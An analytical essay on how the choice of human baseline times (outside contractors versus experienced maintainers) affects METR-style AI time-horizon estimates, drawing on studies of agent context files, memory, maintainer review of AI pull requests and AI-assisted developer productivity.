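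Maintainers would see agents go from barely useful to very useful in the time it takes METR's horizon to double once or twice. After that, the two horizons grow at nearly the same rate. Forecasts of when agents will reach very long horizons hardly change, because 80 minutes is small compared with a month of work. With a doubling time of seven months, the date of a one-month horizon moves by two or three days. The constant factor of ten would move it by 23 months.

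METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If specialists have no advantage on the shortest tasks and a fivefold advantage on the longest, as in Witkin's example, and the advantage grows steadily in between, the true range is 2.3 doublings smaller. A doubling time of seven months then becomes about eight and a half, which is noticeably slower but still exponential growth. In his note, Kwa argues more generally that, over such a wide range, even errors that depend on task length can't affect the doubling time much.

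The argument is weaker for the recent trend, because that trend covers fewer doublings. At 89 days per doubling, there were about eight doublings in 2024 and 2025. If the same fivefold error built up entirely over those two years, the true doubling time would be 123 days. So Tom Cunningham's point about the untimed long tasks matters here. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

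METR also timed short and long tasks differently, which could produce Witkin's pattern. The employees' times for tasks of under a minute leave out the general instructions, while the contractors' times for longer tasks include them. The earliest models' horizons are therefore closer to insider time than those of later models, which would exaggerate the growth between them. Kwa and colleagues calculated a trend without the very short tasks, using only models from 2023 to 2025. The horizon doubled every 172 days, compared with 207 days for all the tasks and years. The two trends cover different periods, so this isn't a clean test, but there is no sign that the difference in timing methods created the growth.

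The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of people to time. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Its estimate of the doubling time of AI time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Steady growth in minutes also need not mean steady growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty rises roughly this way for most task lengths but hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes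 to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Baseliners' unfamiliarity may partly explain this flat stretch. One task might take people 15 minutes and another five mainly because the first has longer instructions or a more awkward way of submitting the answer, which may not make it harder for an agent. This overhead could have that effect only if it varied between tasks. If every task had the same ten minutes of overhead, a task recorded at 11 minutes would involve one minute of real work and a task recorded at 15 minutes would involve five, so difficulty would rise steeply with recorded time just above ten minutes.

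*WeirdML Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, provides a check on the trend that doesn't rely on METR's contractors. It calculates horizons from a different benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long the tasks would take people. It finds a doubling time of about five months for models from June 2023 to February 2026. METR's figure since 2023 is similar, at 131 days, or a little over four months. This suggests that slow contractors alone didn't produce the rapid growth, but the language model's estimates could have their own errors that depend on task length, so the post is only weak evidence about the exact rate.

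### The faster trend on SWE-bench Verified

The choice of human times may have greatly affected the trend on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues used the annotators' time labels to calculate six models' horizons on that benchmark, then compared them with the same models' horizons on METR's tasks.

| AI model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
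| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 min | 16.9 min |
| o1 | 39.2 min | 51.2 min |

The weaker models have far shorter horizons on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, but o1's is slightly longer. The horizon therefore doubles about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024.

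Kwa and colleagues suggest that the labels are responsible, because they seem to understate contractors' times mainly on the easiest tasks. Weak models succeed mostly on those tasks, so their horizons are shorter than they would be in contractor time. Stronger models' horizons depend more on longer tasks, where the labels are closer to contractors' times. The improvement from weak to strong models therefore looks larger than it would with contractor times for every task.

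The six tasks that contractors attempted allow a rough check. Between the shortest label and the one-to-four-hour label, the nominal time rises from 3.9 minutes to 120, or 4.9 doublings. The contractors' average time rises from 32.9 minutes to 131.6, or only two doublings. If the same relation held at all lengths, a horizon that doubled every 70 days in label time would double about every 173 days in contractor time. The labels could therefore more than explain the difference between 70 days and METR's 143. But the check uses only six tasks, the 3.9-minute figure is partly arbitrary, and the two weakest models' horizons are well below that figure.

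The 70-day trend could still be right. It is an error if the labels are too low for easy tasks, but if they are about right for an engineer who knows the code, 70 days may be how fast AI was improving when measured in that engineer's time. Contractors' times would then understate this speed because they include learning the code. The fixed-cost model predicts such a difference for short horizons. Deciding between these explanations would require timing maintainers on the same tasks.

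## Whether AI agents can acquire a maintainer's knowledge

Dividing a horizon by 12, or subtracting 80 minutes from it, assumes that the agent is as new to the codebase as a contractor, which was true of METR's agents. But an employer could let an agent read the company's messages or keep notes from one job to the next, and the agent might then no longer be as new to the codebase.

On METR's own issues, baseliner times predicted a 33% success rate for o1, and maintainer times predicted 80%. This suggests that an agent that acquired all of a maintainer's advantage would gain about 47 percentage points. That figure is an upper limit on the gain from knowledge alone, because some of the maintainers' speed came from skill and practice, but it is still a useful comparison for the experiments' results.

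### Albanie's argument

In 2025 Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher, responded to METR's paper by predicting that time horizons would rise well above METR's trend because agents would soon get the context that employees have. He expected the rise to be sharp at first and then smoother.

He starts with how much onboarding helps people. METR's contractors took roughly ten times as long as its maintainers on the same issues, and he attributes most of that gap to learning the maintainers had already done, though he grants that METR also selects its staff for this kind of work. Familiarity almost certainly makes people faster, but it's unclear by how much. It may account for a factor of only about three on those issues, and nobody has measured its effect on jobs that take weeks.

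Models also read far faster than people, but agents don't get the material that employees absorb. Albanie lists chat threads with other developers, future plans, priorities, emails, conversation transcripts, terminal histories from earlier jobs and the code of every library the project uses. He calls this unused material a "context overhang". Companies hold it back because much of it is in formats meant for people and sharing it creates security risks, but he expected commercial pressure to overcome both obstacles. He is right that METR's agents had none of this material. However, an agent that reads quickly may still fail to find the relevant part and use it. METR's agents failed to comment ten files properly, although a contractor did so using the same repository.

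The argument depends most on whether agents can use the material once they have it. Albanie thinks they will get most of the benefit that employees get from onboarding, and possibly more, because no employee could know 1,000 issues, 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads intimately. He admits that he often sticks with a worse software library to avoid learning a better one, which a model wouldn't have to do. His view is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it and argues only that there is no compelling reason why models couldn't do it.

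He then applies this to METR's chart. Many valuable long tasks need context, but METR fitted its trend to tasks that need little. If METR's longer tasks are meant to represent real work, and agents have the context for that work, the trend will understate their horizons. For example, if maintainers are 12 times as fast as outsiders at every task length, an agent with a 60-minute horizon on self-contained tasks would, given all of the maintainers' context, have a 12-hour horizon on context-heavy work, measured in outsiders' time. That is 3.6 extra doublings, or 25 months of progress at one doubling every seven months.

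However, this assumes the gap stays large on long jobs. If outsiders need only a fixed 80 minutes to learn the code, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would gain 80 minutes from having the context.

### Why o3 didn't settle it

Albanie's forecast was counted as correct after METR measured o3. Kwa and colleagues report that o3's time horizon of 110 minutes was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). But METR obtained that figure from its usual, largely self-contained tasks. A forum discussion of the result, *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, also covers RE-Bench and HCAST scores. o3 had no company emails or chat threads to read, and they would have helped little with those tasks.

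Albanie had classed these tasks as low-context and said that his argument fails if the chart is read purely as a forecast for such tasks. Horizons therefore rose as fast as he predicted, but for some other reason. One possible reason is more training in acting as an agent, which Kwa and colleagues say would probably speed up the trend.

### METR's argument about a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues describe another way for an agent to gain a maintainer's knowledge: learning on the job. They chose to forecast a one-month horizon partly because new hires begin to finish onboarding and produce value after about a month. An agent with that horizon might acquire context as an employee does, and then handle work that depends on it. Their central estimate for reaching a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or about 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. If GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of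 about a working week, a month is two more doublings away, or seven to eight months at the reported pace.

The argument holds only if success on METR's tasks carries over to learning a codebase. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* compares month-long self-contained projects to what a smart intern might do in the first month. Managers give interns such projects because the work requires little context. An intern can finish one and still know very little about the rest of the company's code, and so could an agent. METR grades the finished work, which doesn't show how much the agent has learned about anything else.

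The agent would also need the sources that a new hire learns from, which a longer horizon can't replace. She learns unwritten conventions and the company's priorities mostly by going to meetings, asking colleagues questions, and having reviewers reject her changes and explain why.

The agent also has to retain what it learns. A new hire's first month of learning is useful for years. If an agent loses everything at the end of each job, it has to repeat the equivalent of a month's onboarding before every five-minute fix. One solution is to keep training the model on the company's material while it is in use. Albanie thought this would eventually be worth the cost, but not soon. A simpler one is to store notes for the agent to reread.

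Onboarding can also take far longer than a month, and a one-year horizon is another 3.6 doublings away, or 13 months at the late-2026 pace. At a 50% horizon, onboarding would fail half the time, and an agent that had misunderstood the codebase might not realise it. On the other hand, Kwa and colleagues note that employees often become useful midway through onboarding. An agent given good notes might not need to onboard itself at all.

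### Instructions written by the maintainers

Many projects already provide such notes. AGENTS.md is a text file in which developers describe their codebase to AI agents. It typically includes an overview of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and the project's conventions. More than 60,000 public repositories have a file of this kind.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. The study used 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with one generated by a language model. Hidden tests determined whether each solution worked.

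The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). That p-value implies a true effect between about −1 and +6 points, far below 47 points. The generated files lowered the success rate by 2 points, which could also be chance, and made the agents over 20% more expensive to run.

The researchers' records show that the agents followed what the instruction files said about tools. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But the instruction files didn't help them find the right code. Agents took at least as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as they did without instructions. GPT-5.1 mini kept searching for the instruction file and rereading it, although its text was already in the prompt.

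This is roughly to be expected, since tools are much easier to describe in instructions than the layout of a codebase. The developers' instruction files averaged 641 words, and the codebases averaged 3,337 files. That is about one word for every five files, which is too few for a maintainer to pass on much of what she knows.

The experiment may also understate the value of context. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite them, using the developers' solution as a guide. The new descriptions specified the expected behaviour without giving away the fix. Even without the file, an agent was therefore told what the maintainers wanted, which an outsider often has to ask. Automatic tests also usually can't detect when a solution ignores the project's conventions.

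*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked with no context, with the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, or with reference pages they could open when needed. Success rates were 53%, 56% and 56% respectively for Claude Code, and 59%, 57% and 53% for Codex. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since Khatri estimated by simulation that it would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

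Khatri also examined the attempts that nearly passed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not knowledge of the repository. One agent wrote a whole optimisation step but introduced a bug, which does look like a failure of skill. The cause is less clear in another case, where the task was to renew a login token before it expired and the agent wrote code that retried after the token had failed. Khatri calls this a wrong choice of design pattern, but a maintainer might well have known which pattern to use in this project.

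Knowing that a test suite was slow did seem to save Claude Code time. The instructions for a compiler called opshin include a warning that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per attempt, compared with 3.7 times without it, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. This comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the fact, but the explanation is plausible because any maintainer of opshin would know not to run the full suite after every small change.

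### Memory of earlier tasks

A maintainer learns mostly by working on the code, not by reading instructions. Researchers have tried to give agents similar experience by storing the agents' earlier attempts at tasks from the same repository.

*SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 376 tasks related to earlier ones, for example because one issue mentions another. An agent attempted the earlier tasks first. On a subset of 99 related tasks, the paper compares an agent that started afresh with agents that received a record or a short summary of the earlier work. *REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with the same 99 tasks and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but different agent software. The table gives the share of tasks solved, mostly from a single run per condition.

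| What the agent received | Zhu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 26.3% | 23.2% |
| Summary of the related task | 34.3% | 23.2% |
| Full record of the related task | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| All summaries, to choose from | 22.2% | 24.2% |
| All full records, to choose from | 26.3% | 22.2% |

The only large gain was the eight points that Zhu and colleagues got by supplying the right summary, and it disappeared when Chen and colleagues did the same. On the full set of 376 tasks, the right summary helped all five agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, by one to five points. But the researchers had picked the summary for the agent. When the agent had to choose, it found the right one for only about a third of the tasks. A maintainer rarely has this problem, because when she reads a new bug report she remembers the relevant old one.

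The tasks also make memory look more useful than it normally is. In at least 113 of the 376 cases, the developers had fixed the earlier issue and the new one with the same pull request. The agent's notes on the earlier issue then nearly describe the fix for the new one, although its earlier attempt may have been wrong. Maintainers do see related bugs, but seldom one they have just fixed.

Chen and colleagues' results cast doubt on Albanie's idea that fast reading is enough. Given the full record of a related attempt, over 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), their agent mentioned only 27% of the file and function names in it. It took 50 steps instead of 70, but cost far more and solved only one more task. So the researchers condensed each record into about 270 tokens under four headings: where the fault was, what caused it, how to fix it and how to check the fix. The agent then mentioned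 69% of the names.

With these notes, plus a longer record that it saw once if a test failed, the agent solved 27.6% of tasks, against 24.9% without memory. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.22). The savings were clearer, with costs falling by 17% and the average attempt taking 8.8 minutes instead of 11.9. That is a much smaller speed-up than a maintainer's, but a maintainer has years of experience and the agent had notes on only one earlier issue. The fairer comparison is with a contractor on her second issue in the same codebase, and nobody has published that figure.

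Memory seemed to harm the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 47.5% of the tasks unaided but only 39.4% with memory. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model would have found the fault anyway, and that notes on someone else's fix distract it. They ran each of the stronger models only once per condition, so the size of the loss is uncertain. If the pattern holds, better models will gain less from this kind of memory, whereas Albanie expected a sharp jump. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, also warns that uncurated records of past repairs add noise and lead agents to the wrong examples.

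### Working through a codebase in order

In most of these experiments, the agent starts with ready-made memories and does a single task, whereas a maintainer builds up knowledge over many tasks as the code changes.

*EXPEREPAIR* (2025) describes a repair system that keeps a separate memory for each repository and works through issues in chronological order. On Django, a large web framework, the share of issues solved so far swung between 50% and 100% over the first 20 issues and settled at about 60% by the 80th. The researchers suggest that accumulated memory made performance better and steadier. But a running average gets steadier as the number of issues grows, even if the system learns nothing. With a constant 60% chance of solving each issue, the average would typically be off by 11 percentage points after 20 issues and 5 after 80. To show that the system had learned, the researchers would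 need to compare these results with a run on the same issues in which its memory was wiped after each one.

*CoReMem* (2026) compares agents with and without memory on ChainSWE, a benchmark in which each task starts from the code as the previous tasks left it and the agent doesn't know which tasks come next. Across three models, memory raised the number of tasks solved per token by 41% on average. This is good evidence that memory can save an agent from rediscovering the same things, but not that it helps the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve otherwise, because an agent that solved exactly the same tasks with 29% fewer tokens would show the same gain.

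Other systems learn from what the project's developers did. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), another survey, describes one that uses past commits, linked issues and summaries of active parts of the code, and gets better at finding the code to change. Another turns review comments that developers accepted into standing instructions and a pre-submission checklist. This seems promising for capturing conventions, because reviewers often state a convention for the first time when somebody breaks it. One study in this area rightly tests its system's memory on later pull requests, but centres on a single repository.

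### The comparison nobody has made

The experiments with AGENTS.md compare agents on the same tasks with and without something maintainers wrote. But no published study seems to have given an agent anything like a maintainer's full context, with the chats, plans, old reviews and closed issues on Albanie's list. Several studies have instead removed context. Gloaguen and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both deleted the repository's history, which a human contractor would normally have, so that agents couldn't look up the answer.

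METR could run the missing experiment on its own issues, since it has the repository, the staff and presumably the old messages. An agent would attempt each issue with the code alone, then with the project's history up to the date of the issue, and then with the team's messages as well. If Albanie is right, the agent's success rate should rise from the rate predicted from baseliner times towards the rate predicted from maintainer times. A couple of dozen issues would be enough to detect a gain near 47 points, whereas Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point gain takes 120 to 200.

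Such an experiment would still leave out knowledge that nobody wrote down. An agent can get that only by asking a maintainer, who has to spend time answering. If she spends q minutes on questions, the success rate the agent must exceed to save her time rises from r/m to (q + r)/m, where r is again her review time and m is the time she would need to do the job herself. With METR's average review time of 3.5 minutes, one minute of questions raises the required success rate on a five-minute job from 70% to 90%. On a four-hour job, even if she spent half an hour answering questions, the agent would need to succeed only 14% of the time.

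## How agents perform on work that maintainers judge

In several studies, agents have worked on code without the knowledge its regular developers have. They mostly did worse than their benchmark scores would suggest. Missing context may be part of the reason, but maintainers also reject work that passes automatic tests, and requests at work are often less clear than benchmark instructions.

### Eighteen issues from two open-source projects

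By mid-2025, METR had two results that seemed to conflict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet in METR's trial of AI tools, experienced developers worked more slowly with such models on tasks that often took about an hour. For its *Research Update* of August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from that trial without human help. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue.

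The agent started from the code as it stood before the maintainer's change, on a machine where everything already ran. It never saw the maintainer's tests, which METR used to score its work. In several runs it found the maintainer's solution on GitHub, and METR discarded those runs.

The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues by hand, looking for five kinds of problem. None of the 15 attempts was ready to merge, and each had at least three of the five kinds.

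| Problem | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts untested | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR is confident that the agent didn't need any private information. Its researchers read all 18 issues and found them clear, and both projects have public discussions and good documentation. But an outsider can still be unfamiliar with rules that are all available to read. A maintainer of stdlib-js probably formats her code correctly without thinking about it, while the agent had to find the project's standards and remember to follow them.

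One issue is a request for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting anything a reader sees as a single character, such as an emoji made of several codes. The maintainer's version assumes that its inputs are of the right type, while the agent's version checks each input and raises an error if one is wrong. The issue places the function among the library's low-level "base" functions, and a maintainer who knows how other code uses those may well consider the checks redundant, even though they look like good practice. The issue doesn't specify whether to include them.

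Ignorance of conventions can explain only a few of the failures. In the table, 12 of the 15 attempts had faulty core functionality, so perfect documentation and formatting would have made at most three more acceptable. In those 12, the agent may have misunderstood surrounding code that a maintainer would have known, or it may have programmed badly.

These results also bear on which human time predicts an agent's success. With a 60-minute horizon and the slope of 0.86 used earlier, METR's formula gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 44% chance of completing a 78-minute task, the average maintainer time. The measured success rate of 38% is close to that, and METR concludes that the core of these issues is no harder than HCAST tasks that take people about an hour. However, 78 minutes is how long maintainers took, while HCAST task lengths mostly come from contractors. If an outsider would need 80 minutes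 more than a maintainer, the formula predicts 30%, which is also within the measured range of 19% to 57%. If an outsider would need 12 times as long as a maintainer, it predicts 9%, well below that range.

Manual review supports the opposite conclusion. If 30% of solutions were truly mergeable, the chance of finding none in 15 would be about one in 200, but at 9% it would be about one in four. The test results therefore fit a small familiarity gap, while manual review of the same attempts fits a large one. We can't infer the gap from an agent's failures without knowing how much stricter reviewers are than tests.

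METR also estimated how long someone would need to repair the agent's work. The average was 42 minutes. For attempts that had passed the tests, it was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its researchers made them by comparing the agent's work with the accepted solution, and the maintainers might have made the repairs faster.

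### Maintainers' verdicts on 296 pull requests

In March 2026, METR published a larger review by four active maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They judged 296 AI-written solutions to issues from SWE-bench Verified, mixed with human-written ones, and METR didn't tell them which were which. The AI-written solutions came from five models, the oldest being the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

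Of the 296 solutions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests reject good work, and found that they did so on only one of 27 issues. It therefore counted every solution that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject.

Because the maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written solutions, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues and the maintainers accept 25 of its solutions. Its adjusted rate is 25/0.68, or 37%, 23 points below its test score. The actual gap averaged 24 points across the five models, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after this adjustment, about half of the solutions that passed the tests would have failed review.

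Dividing by 0.68 makes the comparison with people fairer to the agents, because it allows for reviewers who disagree or whose standards have changed. The comparison is still unfair to the agents in that each had a single attempt, while people normally revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR made the review easier than usual by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. It doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

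Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some solutions passed the tests but didn't properly resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some had quality problems, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's standards. A lack of context could contribute to any of these. Someone who doesn't know what other code depends on a function can easily break that code by changing the function, and someone who has never had a pull request rejected by the project won't know all its standards. But a careless programmer who knew the project well could produce the same failures.

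The 24-point gap gives a rough idea of how much human review shortens a horizon. Suppose again that a model passes the tests on 60% of issues and its adjusted acceptance rate is 36%. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, success falls that far when tasks become about three times as long. The model's horizon measured by maintainer acceptance is therefore about a third of its horizon measured by tests. With a steeper slope of 1.5, it is about half.

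This changes how much we can learn about context from METR's internal issues. Maintainers graded o1's solutions to those issues by hand and found 41% to 50% mergeable, while its 39-minute horizon and the maintainers' times predicted 80%. Dividing the horizon by about three to allow for human review lowers that prediction to 62%, and lowers the prediction from the contractors' times from 33% to 16%. The actual result then lies between the two adjusted predictions, somewhat closer to the one from the maintainers' times. Stricter review could therefore account for about half of the shortfall that seemed to come from the agent's lack of context.

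The exact split deserves little weight because the correction is based on other models and on very small code changes. The accepted human solutions in the March 2026 review changed about 17 lines on average, compared with over 500 in the 18-issue test.

The review is less informative about the trend. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error is 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

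METR also asked the maintainers how long they would need to write each solution themselves. Contractors have attempted only six SWE-bench Verified tasks for METR. Paying more contractors to attempt these issues would be a cheap way to estimate the familiarity gap, although the maintainers' times would still be guesses.

### Experienced developers with AI tools

In the trial that supplied the 18 issues, 16 developers worked on 246 issues in open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. For each issue, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

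METR considers the developers' familiarity with their projects one of five likely causes of the slowdown. AI slowed them down more on issues where they reported more experience with that type of task. Another likely cause is that the AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the projects.

Developers who know a codebase well can thus benefit less from AI, both because they work faster without it and because they are more likely to find fault with what it produces. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that anyone would need an hour to get a usable solution from an AI tool. A maintainer who could have fixed the issue in 50 minutes would lose ten minutes by using the tool, while a newcomer who would have needed three hours would save two. The same tool could slow down the people who know a codebase best and still be very useful to people who know it less well.

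The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself. METR randomised the use of AI but not how well developers knew the issue, and the issues they knew best may have been easier or differed in other ways. The trial also included no outsiders for comparison.

Unmergeable code alone doesn't explain the slowdown either. If a maintainer takes 78 minutes on an issue and needs 42 to repair an agent's attempt, starting from the attempt should save her 36 minutes, even if it can't be merged as it is. To end up slower, she must spend more than that on writing prompts, waiting and reading, or METR's repair estimates must be too low. The developers in the trial also worked alongside the AI rather than receiving one finished attempt.

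In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up that used newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger. If those tasks were also mostly in code the developers knew least, the remaining sample would contain too much familiar work.

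### Agents inside AI companies

AI companies can watch agents do insiders' work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, analysed tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose over the period, but in its last six months, researchers stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

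In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam worked out an 80% time horizon from OpenAI's chart. Agents succeeded without intervention on only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and success fell to 80% at about 15 minutes. July's results were similar to those for the whole period. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours, so Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest, though he grants that the two horizons aren't directly comparable.

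How OpenAI's 15 minutes compare with METR's three hours depends on whose time each figure represents. OpenAI describes its figure as "the estimated time a human would take", but it timed nobody and doesn't specify whether this human already knows the code. METR's figure is for skilled people who mostly had little relevant context. If OpenAI's estimate assumes one of its own researchers, an outsider would need longer, and familiarity with the code could account for much of the difference.

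| If outsiders take | OpenAI's 15 minutes become | Remaining gap to three hours |
|---|---|---|
| the same time | 15 min | 12× |
| 3 times as long | 45 min | 4× |
| 80 minutes more | 95 min | 1.9× |
| 12 times as long | 3 h | none |

The table shows only that a difference in units could account for most of the gap in Naam's comparison. Other differences would remain even if both organisations timed the same people. An agent on a METR task gets complete instructions and works alone, while a researcher may give an agent a vague request and correct it halfway through. The correction counts as an intervention, even if a human assistant would also have had to ask for clarification.

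In a second *Research acceleration* report, of November 2026, OpenAI gives success rates for March and October. Fitting METR's curve to them, with each range of task lengths represented by its geometric mean, gives these approximate horizons:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min |
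| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points per month are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% figures are extrapolated to much shorter tasks than those in the data. Still, if agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, that would explain how OpenAI can report rapid progress while Naam sees very little.

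If agents often don't know what the researcher wants, they would be unreliable even on short tasks, because that problem can arise on a job of any length. Broken tools and impossible requests would have a similar effect. In November, Naam tried to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and tool errors in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and his 80% horizon for OpenAI was still only 16 minutes. He puts Google's at about nine minutes. He acknowledges that METR's hours are those of a generally skilled programmer and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster, but he argues that this can't explain gaps as large as the ones he calculates, which are 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. He extrapolated the horizons behind those ratios from a general index of AI capability, which adds another source of error.

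OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks launching them, and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. The coding tasks may depend more on knowledge of OpenAI's software, but they may also be longer or harder. The company warned that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). As researchers learn what agents can do without much context, they may delegate more of that work, which would raise success rates even if the agents stayed the same.

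Infobae also reports a small poll that comes close to comparing an agent with a new hire. Of 28 researchers, 27 preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. This suggests that an agent can be useful to insiders who can direct it even if it isn't familiar with the codebase, although the poll only recorded preferences and didn't measure results.

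#### Estimated hours in the Codex repository

Epoch AI took 7,524 merged pull requests from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three language models estimate how long each would take an experienced engineer without AI. It then added up the estimates for each working day of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of those days contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier.

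The instructions told the models to estimate these hours for an engineer who already knows the codebase and not to count any time for learning it. Comparing these estimates with METR's horizons would therefore mix maintainer time with contractor time. Work listed as a 24-hour day in Epoch AI's data would take outsiders even longer.

Nobody timed this engineer either, and on the typical pull request the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The models, like the annotators of SWE-bench Verified, also saw the finished change, so they may have underestimated how long it takes to find the right place to make it. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper limit on the time AI saved, because engineers without AI would have chosen to build less or to build something different. The figures also describe people working with AI, so they don't measure what an agent could have done alone.

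Epoch AI could reuse the same pull requests to study familiarity. The models could estimate again how long each one would take, this time for a skilled engineer who had never seen the repository. The ratio of the two estimates would give a familiarity gap for thousands of changes of all sizes. These gaps would only be model predictions, but Epoch AI could check them by paying contractors to attempt a few dozen of the changes.

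#### Self-reports at Anthropic

The evidence from Anthropic is harder to assess because the company redacted most of what METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive with AI on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the developers in METR's trial misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Much of the acceleration reportedly came from staff using AI as a research assistant. An agent used this way needs much less context of its own because staff can supply it.

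### Telling context apart from review, goals and feedback

None of these studies isolates familiarity. They differ from METR's benchmark, and from each other, in several ways at once.

| Study | Whose working time | Who judged the work | Human help during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 issues | Maintainers' | Tests, then METR's researchers | None |
| 296 pull requests | None used | Tests, then maintainers | None |
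| Developer trial | Maintainers' | The developers themselves | Throughout |
| OpenAI's agent tasks | An unspecified person's, estimated | An AI classifier | Sometimes |
| Codex pull requests | An insider's, estimated | The project, by merging them | Available throughout |

The effect of stricter review is the easiest to separate, because METR had both tests and people grade the same solutions. The 24 points directly measure the difference between the two sets of grades, but some of that difference comes from the agent's lack of context, as when a maintainer rejects a solution for breaking a convention the agent didn't know. Subtracting all 24 points before estimating the effect of familiarity would therefore remove part of that effect.

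Vague goals probably mattered little in METR's two studies of agents working alone. METR's researchers found the 18 issues clear, and the annotators of SWE-bench Verified had screened out tasks with poor descriptions. Vague goals could matter a lot at OpenAI, because researchers there write requests for their own use and can clarify them later.

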